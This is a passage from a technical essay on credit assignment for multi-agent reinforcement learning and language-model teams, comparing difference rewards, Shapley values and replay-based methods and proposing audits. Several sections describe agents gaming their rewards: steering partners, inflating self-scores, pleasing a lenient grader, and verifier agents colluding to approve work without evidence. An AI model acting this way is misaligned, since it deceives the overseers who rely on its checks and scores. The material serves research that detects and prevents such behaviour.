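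A's break-even ratio is the same under the difference reward as under the Shapley value, because A earns nothing alone and so its Shapley value is half its difference reward. But B is much easier to steer under the difference reward. If A always uses Y, B's advantage from switching is 9, compared with 0.5 under the Shapley value, so B learns 18 times as fast with the same step size. A also needs to use Y in just over 10 of every 19 rounds for B to benefit from switching, compared with more than 18 under the Shapley value.

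B's credit under the Shapley value falls from 9 to 4.5, but a naive learner doesn't take this into account. It only compares its two options given what A is doing now.

### Which schemes give a motive

The table shows A's credit per round before it starts steering, while it insists, and after B has switched:

| Credit scheme | Towards interlocked work | Towards format Y | Motive to steer towards the worse arrangement |
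|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reward** | 10, 5, 9 | 10, 0, 9 | None |
| **COMA** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| **Difference reward** | 0, −5, 9 | 2, −8, 9 | In both games |
| **Shapley value** | 5, −2.5, B never switches | 1, −4, 4.5 | In the format game only |

The difference reward can give a single agent a reason to harm the team, even though it is individually aligned. The proof of alignment assumes that teammates keep behaving as before. Over a training run, however, A's behaviour changes B's policy, which determines what the team would earn without A. The counterfactual term therefore depends on A's earlier actions, as it did when an agent withheld its documentation.

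The remedy is also the same in principle. The imagined situation has to begin before A could influence B, so it must include B's training. Without A, B would have learned to fill all ten orders alone. A's credit would then be 10 − 10 = 0 for independent work and 9 − 10 = −1 for interlocked work, so A would have no reason to steer B towards interlocking. But this requires a separate training run for each agent, with that agent left out. Subtracting a fixed number takes much less computation and also removes the motive, though it doesn't reduce noise.

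A has this motive only if its training accounts for how B will change, or if a selection process favours agents with high total credit over a long run.

### Has the partner's goal changed?

A partner that behaves differently after steering may have adapted only to the steerer. A designer can test whether the change extends beyond that agent by varying one factor at a time.

The first check is whether the steerer's changing behaviour caused the result. Lee and colleagues repeated their prisoner's dilemma runs with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards. The naive partner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so in the original runs it had learned to cooperate because of the way DUOS changed over time. But this check can miss steering by a fixed policy, because an agent that always interlocks will teach its partner to interlock without changing its own behaviour.

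The designer then replaces A with a new partner that always works independently, clears B's memory of earlier rounds and turns off its learning. If B goes back to working independently, it had only adapted to A within the episode. If it keeps interlocking, training has stored the habit in its weights. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each trained pair together, so their results don't show how the partner would have behaved with anyone else.

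A stored habit is still weak evidence of a changed goal. If the designer turns learning back on, B's advantage from interlocking is −5, so it should gradually unlearn the habit. With the step size used earlier, a B that interlocks in 99% of rounds would take about 216 rounds to fall to 50%. Interlocking during that time may only reflect slow learning. The designer therefore needs to compare B's unlearning time with that of a second agent that learned to interlock equally often from ordinary partners. Ordinary training can also leave lasting preferences, as Brown and Young found in their mazes.

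The strongest evidence that A's steering changed what B pursues, as well as how B responds to A, would come from new tasks with new partners and a different credit rule, where interlocking lowers B's own reward. B would have to still choose to interlock in those tasks, and do so more often than the comparison agent.

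## What happens in teams of language models?

An agent in the two-methods game has only two actions, but a language model's action is a whole message. Designers can't list every message an agent might have written, so they can't calculate COMA's average over all possible actions. They have to choose a few alternatives to compare with the real message and find or estimate what each would have led to. Those choices also determine what an agent would have to influence to inflate its credit.

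### Removing, resampling, replaying and grading

Suppose a planner writes a plan and a coder follows it. The coder's program passes its tests 65% of the time with this plan, 70% on average across the planner's plans, and 60% with no plan.

If the designers remove the plan, its credit is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, so it is better than no plan. If they resample it from the planner's own policy, its credit is 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05, so it is worse than what the planner usually produces.

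Both calculations replay the run from just before the plan, so the coder writes a new program for each alternative. Designers can also have another model grade each agent's contribution. This needs no alternative runs, but credit then depends on what the grader rates highly.

Chen and colleagues deleted the first message in a three-agent team on 150 mathematics problems. The success rate moved up or down by about 16 percentage points on average, although part of that is sampling noise. Replacing the message with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

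They also compared replay with a critic. In a two-agent team, they ranked alternative messages using four replays of each, then compared the ranking with one from 16 fresh replays. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-replay rankings. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, and it still scored lower than replay when trained on four times as many runs.

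Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team on replayed credit, a method they call C3. With answers limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), the team solved 82.8% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. A team trained with a shared score solved 74.5%, and one trained with a critic solved 69.3%. But with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already solved 88.5%, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to answer briefly. C3 also processed 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method.

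In a May 2026 survey, Zhang found no other method in the sample that calculated counterfactual credit for single messages. Malenfant also uses replays to assign credit, but uses that credit to choose better prompts for the agents instead of changing their weights.

A replay can still mislead if the transcript leaves out something important. Zhang's later survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), proves that text alone may not show whether a message helped or hurt. Suppose a team's server runs either old or new software, each half the time. An agent can see which version is running and always writes its file in the matching format, so every run succeeds, but the log doesn't record the software. If new files work on both kinds of server and old files work only on old ones, the new format is better. If old files work on both and new files work only on new ones, the old format is better. Both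 cases produce the same log, so the designers have to restore the server as well as the text to tell them apart.

### CCPO's mixed results

CCPO, whose theorem about safe baselines appeared earlier, relies on removal. Li and colleagues trained their Thinker and Solver pairs on mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. Both versions used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which judges each run against other runs on the same prompt. The table shows how many percentage points CCPO gained or lost on four test sets:

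| Model used for both agents | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | +1.0 | +15.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | +1.6 | +10.0 | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | +2.2 | −12.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | +1.4 | +10.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 |

Li and colleagues report scores on a fifth set, AIME25, for two of these models, and CCPO did worse with both. Overall, CCPO scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a related learning algorithm, GSPO, it scored higher in seven of 15, lower in five and the same in three. One of the lower scores was on MATH500, where a pair's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 84.4%.

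Every score comes from a single training run, and the gains on MATH500 under GRPO are five to 11 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. CCPO also needed extra runs of the Solver to calculate its credit. The results suggest that counterfactual credit can help such pairs, but not that it does so reliably.

Li and colleagues' results also bear on whether the Thinker's credit grew because the Solver became dependent on it. When they removed the Thinker from three trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points. But the trained Solvers alone still scored 1.6 to 5.8 points higher than the untrained pairs, so training had not made the Solvers helpless without the Thinker. The Solver also gets credit for answering alone, which works against such dependence.

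### Letting the agents score each other

Li and colleagues' other method, SEPO (self-evaluated credit for policy optimisation), replaces the counterfactual with the agents' opinions. Each agent scores itself and its partner. The algorithm blends an agent's self-score with the score its partner gave it, then divides by the pair's total, so the two agents' weights add up to one. An external check gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An agent with weight w then receives

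1 + 0.2w if the answer is right, and −1 − 0.2w if it is wrong.

A high score therefore brings more credit after a success and more blame after a failure:

| Thinker's weight | Thinker and Solver, right answer | Thinker and Solver, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.10, 1.10 | −1.10, −1.10 |
| **0.75** | 1.15, 1.05 | −1.15, −1.05 |
| **1** | 1.20, 1.00 | −1.20, −1.00 |

The two agents gain nothing by praising each other. If both give everyone top marks, each gets a weight of 0.5, just as if both had given everyone low marks. Total credit is always 2.2 after a right answer and −2.2 after a wrong one, so the scores can only move credit between the agents.

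But one agent can gain at the other's expense. If the pair is right 80% of the time, an agent with a weight of 0.5 averages 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66. By scoring itself high and its partner low, it might raise its weight to 1 and its average to 0.72. It would still gain if this lowered the pair's success rate to anything above 77.5%. SEPO is therefore not individually aligned, although the possible loss to the team is small.

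If the pair is usually wrong, each agent does better by giving the weight to its partner instead. An agent therefore does best by claiming credit when it expects the answer to be right and passing it to its partner when it doesn't. The scores would then reflect how confident the agents are in the answer and would be a poor measure of what each contributed.

An optional step subtracts an agent's average weight over all runs on the same prompt. The agent then gains nothing by boasting in every run, but it still gains by boasting only in the runs that are likely to succeed.

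The factor of 0.2 also offers less protection than it seems to, because the learning algorithm rescales rewards within each group of runs. Suppose all four runs on an easy problem are right, and an agent's weights are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Its rewards are 1.08, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.12. After the algorithm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, they become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. By comparison, in a group with two right and two wrong answers and equal weights, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. On problems the pair always solves, training therefore responds only to the scores, and the factor of 0.2 does not weaken their effect.

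This shows that the models had an incentive, but not that they learned to follow it. Li and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee for SEPO and warn that agents may exploit self- and peer-scoring. SEPO did better than the shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in six, but these results also come from single runs.

### Shapley values, in name and in theory

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposes SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner hands out subtasks to workers. The method is named after the Shapley value, but it gives each worker a difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result with that worker masked out. The planner receives the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Every agent also receives the team's result and a score for using tools correctly.

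The planner therefore has a reason not to arrange backups. Suppose a question depends on one fact, which any worker finds 80% of the time. The planner's reward gives equal weight to the team's result and the workers' average credit, and the tool score stays the same. If the planner sends one worker, it averages 0.8 for the result and 0.8 for the worker's credit, or 1.6 in total.

If the planner sends two workers independently, the team succeeds 96% of the time. But each worker gets credit only when the other fails, so the average credit falls to 0.16 and the planner's total to 1.12. The planner loses 0.48 by making the team more reliable. SHARP averages the credits instead of adding them, so the planner at least gains nothing by splitting one job among many necessary workers.

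SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. The share of workers with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, but this share comes from the same leave-one-out calculation, so it would also rise if the planner stopped arranging backups.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose genuine Shapley credit for teams of language models, but offer only theory. To estimate what a smaller team would earn, they would replay the transcript up to the missing agent's first turn and let the remaining agents continue. They argue that an agent can't increase its share by sabotaging others, because that would shrink the total. The writers who used private shorthand in the earlier example are an exception, because they took credit from the checker while the total stayed the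 same.

Yang and colleagues then divide each agent's credit among its messages. A judge marks each message as supporting the agent's overall contribution (+1), working against it (−1) or neutral (0). Yang and colleagues state that the messages' credits add up to the agent's credit, but their formula guarantees this only if no message is marked −1. If an agent has a credit of 4, three messages marked +1 and one marked −1, the messages receive 1, 1, 1 and −1. These add up to 2, not 4, so the total is no longer fixed at the agent's credit.

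In *Shapley-Coop* by Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), agents estimate their own shares through prompts and negotiate payments. In one game, an agent pays 1 to pull a lever so that its partner can escape and earn 10. A fair split of the remaining 9 gives each agent 4.5, so the partner should pay 5.5. Hua and colleagues tested the method in two games and a simulated software company, and report better cooperation. A self-interested agent would still gain by overstating its share if its partner believed it.

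### A weak grader and a team that tries to please it

All these methods assume that someone can measure the team's success. Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford course project from 2026, studies what happens when a weaker model judges it. Three agents, each based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, discussed programming problems and submitted code. A 3-billion-parameter model read the conversation and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1. The agents trained on that score. Park also ran the real tests, but used their results only for analysis.

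Park compared three credit rules, along with a single agent working alone:

- **Shared reward:** every agent gets the grader's score.
- **Per-agent grades:** the grader scores each agent's contribution separately.
- **Counterfactual credit:** each agent gets the grader's score minus the score after Park resampled that agent's contribution and kept the others fixed.

Each version trained five times from different random seeds. The table shows results on 50 new problems, and the last column is how far the grader's score exceeded the true pass rate, with its standard error:

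| Credit rule | True pass rate | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| **Shared reward** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| **Per-agent grades** | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| **Counterfactual credit** | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The grader was lenient. Averaged over all versions, its scores were 0.61 for failing code and 0.73 for working code. It gave failing code at least 0.5 on 40.5% of problems, and working code less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. It praised one team's clear understanding and peer review even though the team's code had failed every test.

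Park concludes that counterfactual credit makes a team less likely to exploit a weak grader. There is no theoretical reason to expect this, because an exact baseline does not change the average direction of an ordinary policy gradient, which here is towards a higher score from the grader. If an agent raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 by announcing that every test passes, it earns a counterfactual credit of 0.3, even though the code is no better.

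The most likely explanation is the unusual way Park used the credit. The algorithm first calculated an advantage for the whole team, which is positive if the run scored above the average of its group and negative if it scored below. It then multiplied this advantage by each agent's credit. Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1, and an agent's contribution raised or lowered the score by 0.3:

| Team's run | Contribution raised the score | Contribution lowered the score |
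|---|---|---|
| **Above average** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Below average** | −0.3 | +0.3 |

In below-average runs, the signs are reversed, so training discourages contributions that pleased the grader and encourages those that did not. This partly cancels the effect of the above-average runs, so the team is under less pressure to please the grader. Under the other two rules, credit is never negative, so the sign never flips.

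Smaller updates could have the same effect. Under the shared reward, the algorithm multiplied the advantage by a score that averaged about 0.75. Counterfactual credit averages close to zero when the replacement comes from the agent's own policy, so updates based on it may have been much smaller. But many training algorithms partly correct for such differences in size.

Both explanations fit the grader's scores, which were lower for the team trained with counterfactual credit than for either of the other teams. But that team did learn something, as its true pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.15 under the shared reward.

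The multiplication may also have favoured substance over tone. If the grader scores a conversation highly for its polite, organised tone, resampling one agent's part leaves most of that tone in place, so the credit, and therefore the update, is small.

Park also kept the teammates' later messages fixed, which can bias credit, as in the earlier example where B copied A. The bias could raise or lower an agent's credit. For example, if an agent only discussed the problem, resampling its message leaves the code unchanged and tests only how the discussion reads to the grader.

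Chance is a less likely explanation, but it can't be ruled out for every comparison. Counterfactual credit and the shared reward differ in gap by about 2.6 standard errors. The difference is about four standard errors for per-agent grades but only 1.4 for the single agent, so counterfactual credit did not clearly reduce the gap in the single-agent comparison. All of these results come from one pair of models and one kind of task.

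To separate these explanations, Park could use the counterfactual difference as the advantage, without multiplying. If the gap remained small, the multiplication would not be the cause. Park could also compare the teams at points in training when they have the same grader score. If their pass rates also matched, the shared-reward team would just have moved further in the same direction.

The experiment doesn't show that the agents colluded. In one of Park's tests for collusion, a simple classifier was trained to predict from the conversation whether the grader had over-rewarded it by more than usual. The classifier was right 67% to 74% of the time, but it did best on the single agent, which had nobody to collude with. It had probably learned which kinds of text the grader tends to reward.

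### Agents that approve each other's work

In many teams, one agent checks another's work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how such checks break down in *PROVE* and trained a model to keep checking. When the checks break down, the agents collude over verdicts, but they don't manipulate counterfactual credit, because their reward contains no counterfactual term. Luo and colleagues note that OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of a July 2026 security incident.

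They used a game from earlier work by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Over ten episodes, two agents each solve a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the messages can carry only about 1,000. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to reject every time.

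However, the feedback rewards accepting work without seeing the log. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and the work is correct 87% of the time. Without the log, a verdict therefore earns 8.7 points on average if it accepts and 1.3 if it rejects. The agents remember this feedback and write notes to themselves after each episode, so their behaviour changes while their weights stay fixed. In the earlier study, 98 of 100 agents based on the model Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log.

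Accepting benefits an agent regardless of what the other does, so the two need no agreement. In interlocked work, by contrast, an agent that switches alone loses credit. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log, but each agent can learn to do this independently. An agent also teaches its partner to stop checking just by doing its own work well, because the partner is marked wrong each time it rejects correct work.

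An obvious remedy is to punish agents for accepting bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection −1, and a wrong acceptance −1 minus an extra penalty λ. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting without evidence pays more whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty needed to keep the agents checking grows as they become more reliable. It has to be above about 11 when they are 87% reliable, above 36 at 95%, and above 196 at 99%, so the right value changes as they learn.

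PROVE avoids this by rewarding a verdict according to the evidence for it:

| Evidence received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Full log, work correct** | 1 | −1 |
| **Full log, work incorrect** | −1 | 1 |
| **No full log** | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting the work is better, no matter how reliable the other agent is. But an agent that rejects everything earns less than one that obtains the log and judges the work correctly. A program checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for its text, so the agents can't earn the reward by persuading a grader.

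The method also credits each turn separately. A verdict gets its own reward, a message gets the average reward of the two verdicts it may affect, and a note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. The algorithm compares each turn with the same turn in other runs of the same tasks. If it gave every turn the run's total reward, it would reinforce bad verdicts in runs that went well overall.

Turns spent on an agent's own task get a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. Without this reward, training damaged the agents' other work. After four rounds, task success was 80.8% without it and 86.7% with it.

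Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games. The agents still received the misleading feedback, but only the new reward changed their weights. On ten new sequences of ten episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0% (one episode). Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%.

After training, the agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but they wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32% of such rejections, down from 78%. When they did write one, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%.

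Trained agents kept the change even when their partner was untrained. In these mixed pairs, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent did so in 69.0%. The effect of training also persisted when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

The fall to 1.0% applies to games where the log couldn't be sent. When it could be sent, trained agents still accepted work without an exact copy in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Many of those acceptances followed a log that was nearly complete or differed only in formatting. When the check ignored formatting and punctuation, the figure fell from 35.0% to 21.0%.

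The evidence comes from one model and one game. The method also requires a rule based on evidence that a program can check, such as whether a log arrived or tests passed. If deciding what counts as good evidence takes judgement, the designers need a grader again, and the agents can learn to produce whatever it scores highly.

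## How to test a credit scheme and choose between them

A team can check for most of these weaknesses before a full training run. The first check needs only the credit formula, the next few involve rerunning single situations with different actions, and the one that takes the most compute requires retraining an agent.

The worked example is the two-methods game with a third agent, C, which always fills one extra order of its own. The team return is now 11 when A and B work independently, 10 when they interlock and 6 when they mix methods. The designers plan to train all three agents on difference rewards.

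### Mark what each credit depends on

The team starts by writing out each agent's credit and listing whose choices can change each part of it:

| Agent | Real return depends on | Counterfactual term depends on | Credit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A and B | B | A and B |
| **B** | A and B | A | A and B |
| **C** | A and B | A and B | Nobody's choice |

C's order adds 1 to both terms of A's credit, so it cancels out. But A's and B's methods affect each other's counterfactual terms, which is a warning sign because each agent can make the other look more valuable.

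In longer tasks, actions also affect credit through later events. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal way to trace these effects. The method starts with the agents whose states and actions enter a reward directly, then repeatedly adds the agents that influence those agents' later states. Designers who trace the counterfactual term in the same way will find cases like the withheld documentation, where an agent's own earlier choice lowers the term.

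*MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents on one step at a time, applies a similar test to a causal diagram. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, such chains run through every later state and reward. In a credit scheme, if a chain runs from A's behaviour through B's training to A's credit, A could have a motive to steer B.

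The list should also show who produces the critic's training data, who can create new agents, and who collects credit through more than one identity.

This check requires no runs, but it shows only what could happen, not whether an agent would benefit from it. It also misses any link the designers forgot to draw, such as a shared file that survives between episodes.

### Change one agent at a time

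Next, the team changes one agent's action, holds the others fixed, and compares the change in that agent's credit with the change in the team return. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turn this into a score called the degree of factoredness. It is the share of sampled changes for which

[g(z) − g(z′)] · [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0

where g is the agent's reward, and the situations z and z′ differ only in what that agent does.

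Agogino and Tumer tested the score on thirty simulated rovers that explored a plane and earned the team points for observing targets. Only the closest observation of each target counted. One candidate reward scored each rover as if it were alone. This reward was easy to learn from, but in some kinds of situation it changed in the opposite direction from the team return more often than in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer could see this before any training, from situations recorded while the rovers moved at random. Their follow-up paper, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008), reports that the method selected good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations.

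The three-agent game allows only four comparisons, because A and B can each switch methods while the other uses either one. Under difference rewards, credit and return change by the same amount in all four. Under Shapley values, they move in the same direction in only two, because when one agent stops interlocking and its partner continues, the agent that stopped gains credit while the return falls. The degree of factoredness is therefore 100% for difference rewards and 50% for Shapley values.

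The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents and 20 actions each, as in the wildfire simulator, there are 152 ways to change one agent's action in each situation. Testing them takes more runs if the outcomes are random.

A credit scheme can have problems even with a perfect score. The score counts only the direction of each change, so it would miss the habit described earlier that helps slightly on three tasks and does serious damage on two. Designers should therefore record the size of each change as well. The formula also counts a change that has no effect as a failure, so it is best to report ties separately. Because only one agent changes at a time, the score doesn't measure what a group could gain by changing together.

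### Change several agents together

For groups, the team looks for the joint change that adds most to the group's total credit and records the change in the team return beside it. Starting from independent work, the three-agent game gives:

| Who switches to interlocking | Group's total credit | Team return |
|---|---|---|
| **A alone** | 0 to −5 | 11 to 6 |
| **B alone** | 0 to −5 | 11 to 6 |
| **A and B together** | 0 to 18 | 11 to 10 |

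The bad result is in the last row, where the pair gains 18 while the team loses one order. C's credit stays at 1 throughout, so no agent outside the pair would see a change in its own credit.

Designers need both the credit and return columns because a group can also gain credit by helping the team. Under the shared reward, an interlocked pair that switches to independent work raises its total credit from 20 to 22 and the team's return from 10 to 11.

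The audit's result also depends on where it starts. If A and B are already interlocked, no joint change raises their difference rewards, because they have already made the profitable switch. Designers should therefore also run the audit from the best arrangement they know of, even if the trained agents never use it.

Counterfactual baselines can cause a false alarm here. Suppose A and B each interlock 1% of the time, then both switch to interlocking for one round. COMA's credit for the pair, calculated with the old policies, rises from 0.1 to about 7.9. If they keep interlocking, the baseline reflects their new policies and their credit falls to zero. The test should therefore recalculate the baseline after the switch.

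Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, measure a similar quantity, coalition exploitability, which is the largest average gain per member that any group can get by changing together. Here it is 9. Averaging assumes that members can share their gains. In the damage example, the pair gains 6 in total, but the agent that causes the damage loses 1. Designers should therefore also list each member's gain to see whether the arrangement needs some form of payment.

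Testing every group of agents quickly becomes impractical. From a single starting point, eight agents with 20 actions each can make 10,108 changes in pairs and 384,104 in threes. The list of dependencies helps to narrow down which groups to test. Liu and colleagues draw a graph that links two agents if both can affect the same agent's reward. They prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that the time to find the arrangement with the lowest exploitability must grow exponentially with how entangled this graph is. Their algorithm achieves that rate, so a large team is manageable if its links are sparse.

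The same graph can guide an audit of a given arrangement. In the earlier company with 500 separate pairs of agents, only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs have linked credit under difference rewards, and the agents in any other pair can gain nothing from each other.

### Search with learned exploiters

When a team has too many possible actions to list, designers can train agents to find the profitable ones. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) does this for single exploiters. At every step, six agents each claim a resource or leave it to others, and if several claim it, they waste part of it. Savcı freezes a trained team, adds a new agent and trains it to take as much as it can.

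The new agent learned to claim almost nothing during the first three quarters of an episode. In the last quarter, when the others had little time left to respond, it claimed about 65% of the time. But when conflicts wasted most of the resource, a simple script that always claimed took more than the trained agent did. Savcı therefore reports the worse of the two results.

To test for collusion, designers could train two or more new agents to maximize their total credit. If the agents find a gain, that proves the scheme is exploitable. If they find none, they may just have failed to learn the right strategy, so it is worth also testing scripted agents that use known tricks, such as private shorthand or idle backups.

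*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of language models by giving two agents in a team a private channel they could use to collude. A control team does the same task without the channel. The audit then compares the agents' regret, which is how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own action. If the pair has less regret than its teammates, it has a "coalition advantage".

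With no instruction to collude, this advantage was larger than in the control team for 11 of 19 models. Chance would produce a count at least that high about one time in three, so the count alone is weak evidence. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage grew for 15 models, and chance would produce a count at least that high about one time in a hundred. Another model read the messages and rated them for collusion. Its rating rose by at least one point out of five for two models without the instruction and for 15 with it. Some pairs planned to collude but acted normally, so messages alone are not enough to establish collusion.

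The coalition advantage would not detect the switch in the three-agent game if designers calculated it from difference rewards. No agent can gain by changing alone in either arrangement, so every agent's regret is zero in both. Nakamura and colleagues also report the whole team's loss, which would show the missing order. Their audit covers only one-step decisions and assumes that the designers know who is in the coalition. Designers also cannot use it to determine whether a pair gained from secrecy or just from being able to communicate more. A control team with an extra public channel would help with this.

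### Grade estimated credit against replay

If a critic estimates the counterfactual term, all these checks should use both its estimates and the true returns. In the three-agent game, forcing A and B to both work independently for one round is enough to fill the empty cell described earlier.

Larger teams need a fuller comparison of the critic's credit with credit from replaying each of an agent's possible actions, as Moghaddasi did in the wildfire simulator. The number of replays is the number of agents times the actions per agent times the repetitions, and halving the noise takes four times as many repetitions.

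A useful standard for comparison is to give every action zero credit. If the critic's error is larger than the error of that empty guess, its credit is badly scaled, as it was for all four critics in the main wildfire audit. Some learning algorithms rescale credit anyway, so Moghaddasi also compares the two sets after giving them the same overall size. The critic's error, relative to giving zero credit, is then

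2(1 − ρ)

where ρ measures how closely the two sets of credit point in the same direction. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The critic therefore beats the empty guess only if ρ is above 0.5.

The replayed credit must also be precise enough to judge the critic by, so designers should set a minimum signal-to-noise ratio in advance, as Moghaddasi did. If the replays fall below it, designers cannot tell which actions the critic ranks wrongly. A critic that passes this test can still leave the scheme open to collusion, because the interlocked pair's 18 units of credit are exactly what the difference reward assigns.

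### Retrain the partner without the suspected steerer

To test whether A is steering B, designers train B twice from the same starting point, once with A and once with a scripted agent in A's place. Suppose A insists on interlocking for 1,000 rounds and B switches after 270. A earns a total credit of 9 × 730 − 5 × 270 = 5,220. The team fills 8,920 orders, compared with 11,000 if the scripted agent and B both work independently. The result is bad if A gains, the team loses and B learns a different habit.

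The runs have to be long enough, because after 400 rounds A would still be 180 units behind and its behaviour would look like a mistake. Designers also need several pairs of runs, because training varies by chance. If A's presence made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance of eight pairs all pointing towards steering.

This check takes the most compute because it needs an extra training run for every suspected agent and every repetition. It can also miss steering if the replacement has learned to steer in the same way, so a scripted replacement is safer than another agent from the same training process. If two agents steer B together, replacing only one of them may change nothing.

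### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Agents can achieve a high team return in ways the designers did not intend. Malenfant built the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game to test for this by changing the task while keeping the agents' instructions fixed.

Each of two agents has a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, but one is unsafe, and an agent cannot find the unsafe option in its own case. It can either answer a separate question for a local reward or give up some reward to learn the other agent's unsafe option, which it can then post as a warning. Each agent then chooses an option for its own case, and the team succeeds if both choose the most valuable safe one.

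The score weights correct local answers at 0.35, correct final choices at 0.15 and team success at 0.50, and subtracts 0.10 for queries. All except team success are averages over the two agents. If both agents query, warn each other and choose correctly, the score is 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55.

In the original game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, but the agents aren't told this. An agent that discovers this can choose the second most valuable option without a warning. It can then answer its local question too, so the highest possible score rises to 1.00.

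Malenfant optimised the agents' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and scores, then rewrites its instructions. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the agents' query rate fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. All three optimised prompts contained the hidden rule.

Malenfant then froze the prompts and changed the rule. In one version, an option's value no longer predicted whether it was unsafe. In another, the least valuable option was the unsafe one. The table shows team success for Muse Spark 1.1, including prompts from CREDIT, Malenfant's own method:

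| Prompts | Original rule | No rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before optimisation** | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| **Optimised with GEPA** | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| **Optimised with CREDIT** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that the changed games were not too hard, so the collapse in the second row came from relying on the old rule. Averages can hide such a difference. Of three GEPA prompts for Claude Opus 4.8, one always queried and succeeded in every version, while the other two collapsed as Muse's did. The three prompts averaged 41.7% success without a rule, which could easily be mistaken for the result of a single unreliable strategy.

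### How CREDIT rewards useful questions

CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) prevents the shortcut by training on matched versions of each episode. In each agent's case, either of the two most valuable options may be the unsafe one, so two agents have four versions. The agents see the same text in all four until they query, so no rule based on that text alone can solve them all.

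The method then replays each version with and without an agent's query. Suppose B queries for A's benefit, and A must decide whether to do the same for B. If A queries, the team scores 0.55. If A answers its local question instead and B guesses wrongly, the team scores 0.20, so the query raises the score by 0.35. But if B guesses correctly, the team scores 0.775 without A's query, so querying lowers the score by 0.225.

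A's credit is the smallest of these gains over the four versions, or zero if that is negative. This rule is strict because A's query can help in half the versions and still receive no credit. That happens if B always picks the most valuable option when it gets no warning, since B is then right in the other half without A's query. But CREDIT also evaluates prompts by their score in the worst version, which still favours querying because it is 0.55 if both agents query and 0.35 if neither does.

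The Muse and Opus agents queried every time and succeeded in every version with all three of their CREDIT prompts. The smaller OLMo-7B queried 99.0% of the time in the original game, but its team succeeded in only 42.2% of episodes because the agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

Replay also showed that many of Muse's queries were unnecessary. The queries improved on the best run without a query in 40.9% of cases under the original rule and 7.3% under the reversed one. Agents that always check are robust, but they waste checks when the answer is easy to guess.

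Designers can apply the same kind of intervention to a credit scheme. In the three-agent game, they could freeze A and B and remove one of them at random. The independent team would still fill 11 orders, while the interlocked team would fall from 10 to 1. This test works only if the designers think of the right thing to change.

### Which scheme to choose

The table compares the four schemes. Every column except the last assumes a single simultaneous decision, and every column except the one on estimation assumes exact credit. Splitting into several names matters only when one owner collects the credit for all of them.

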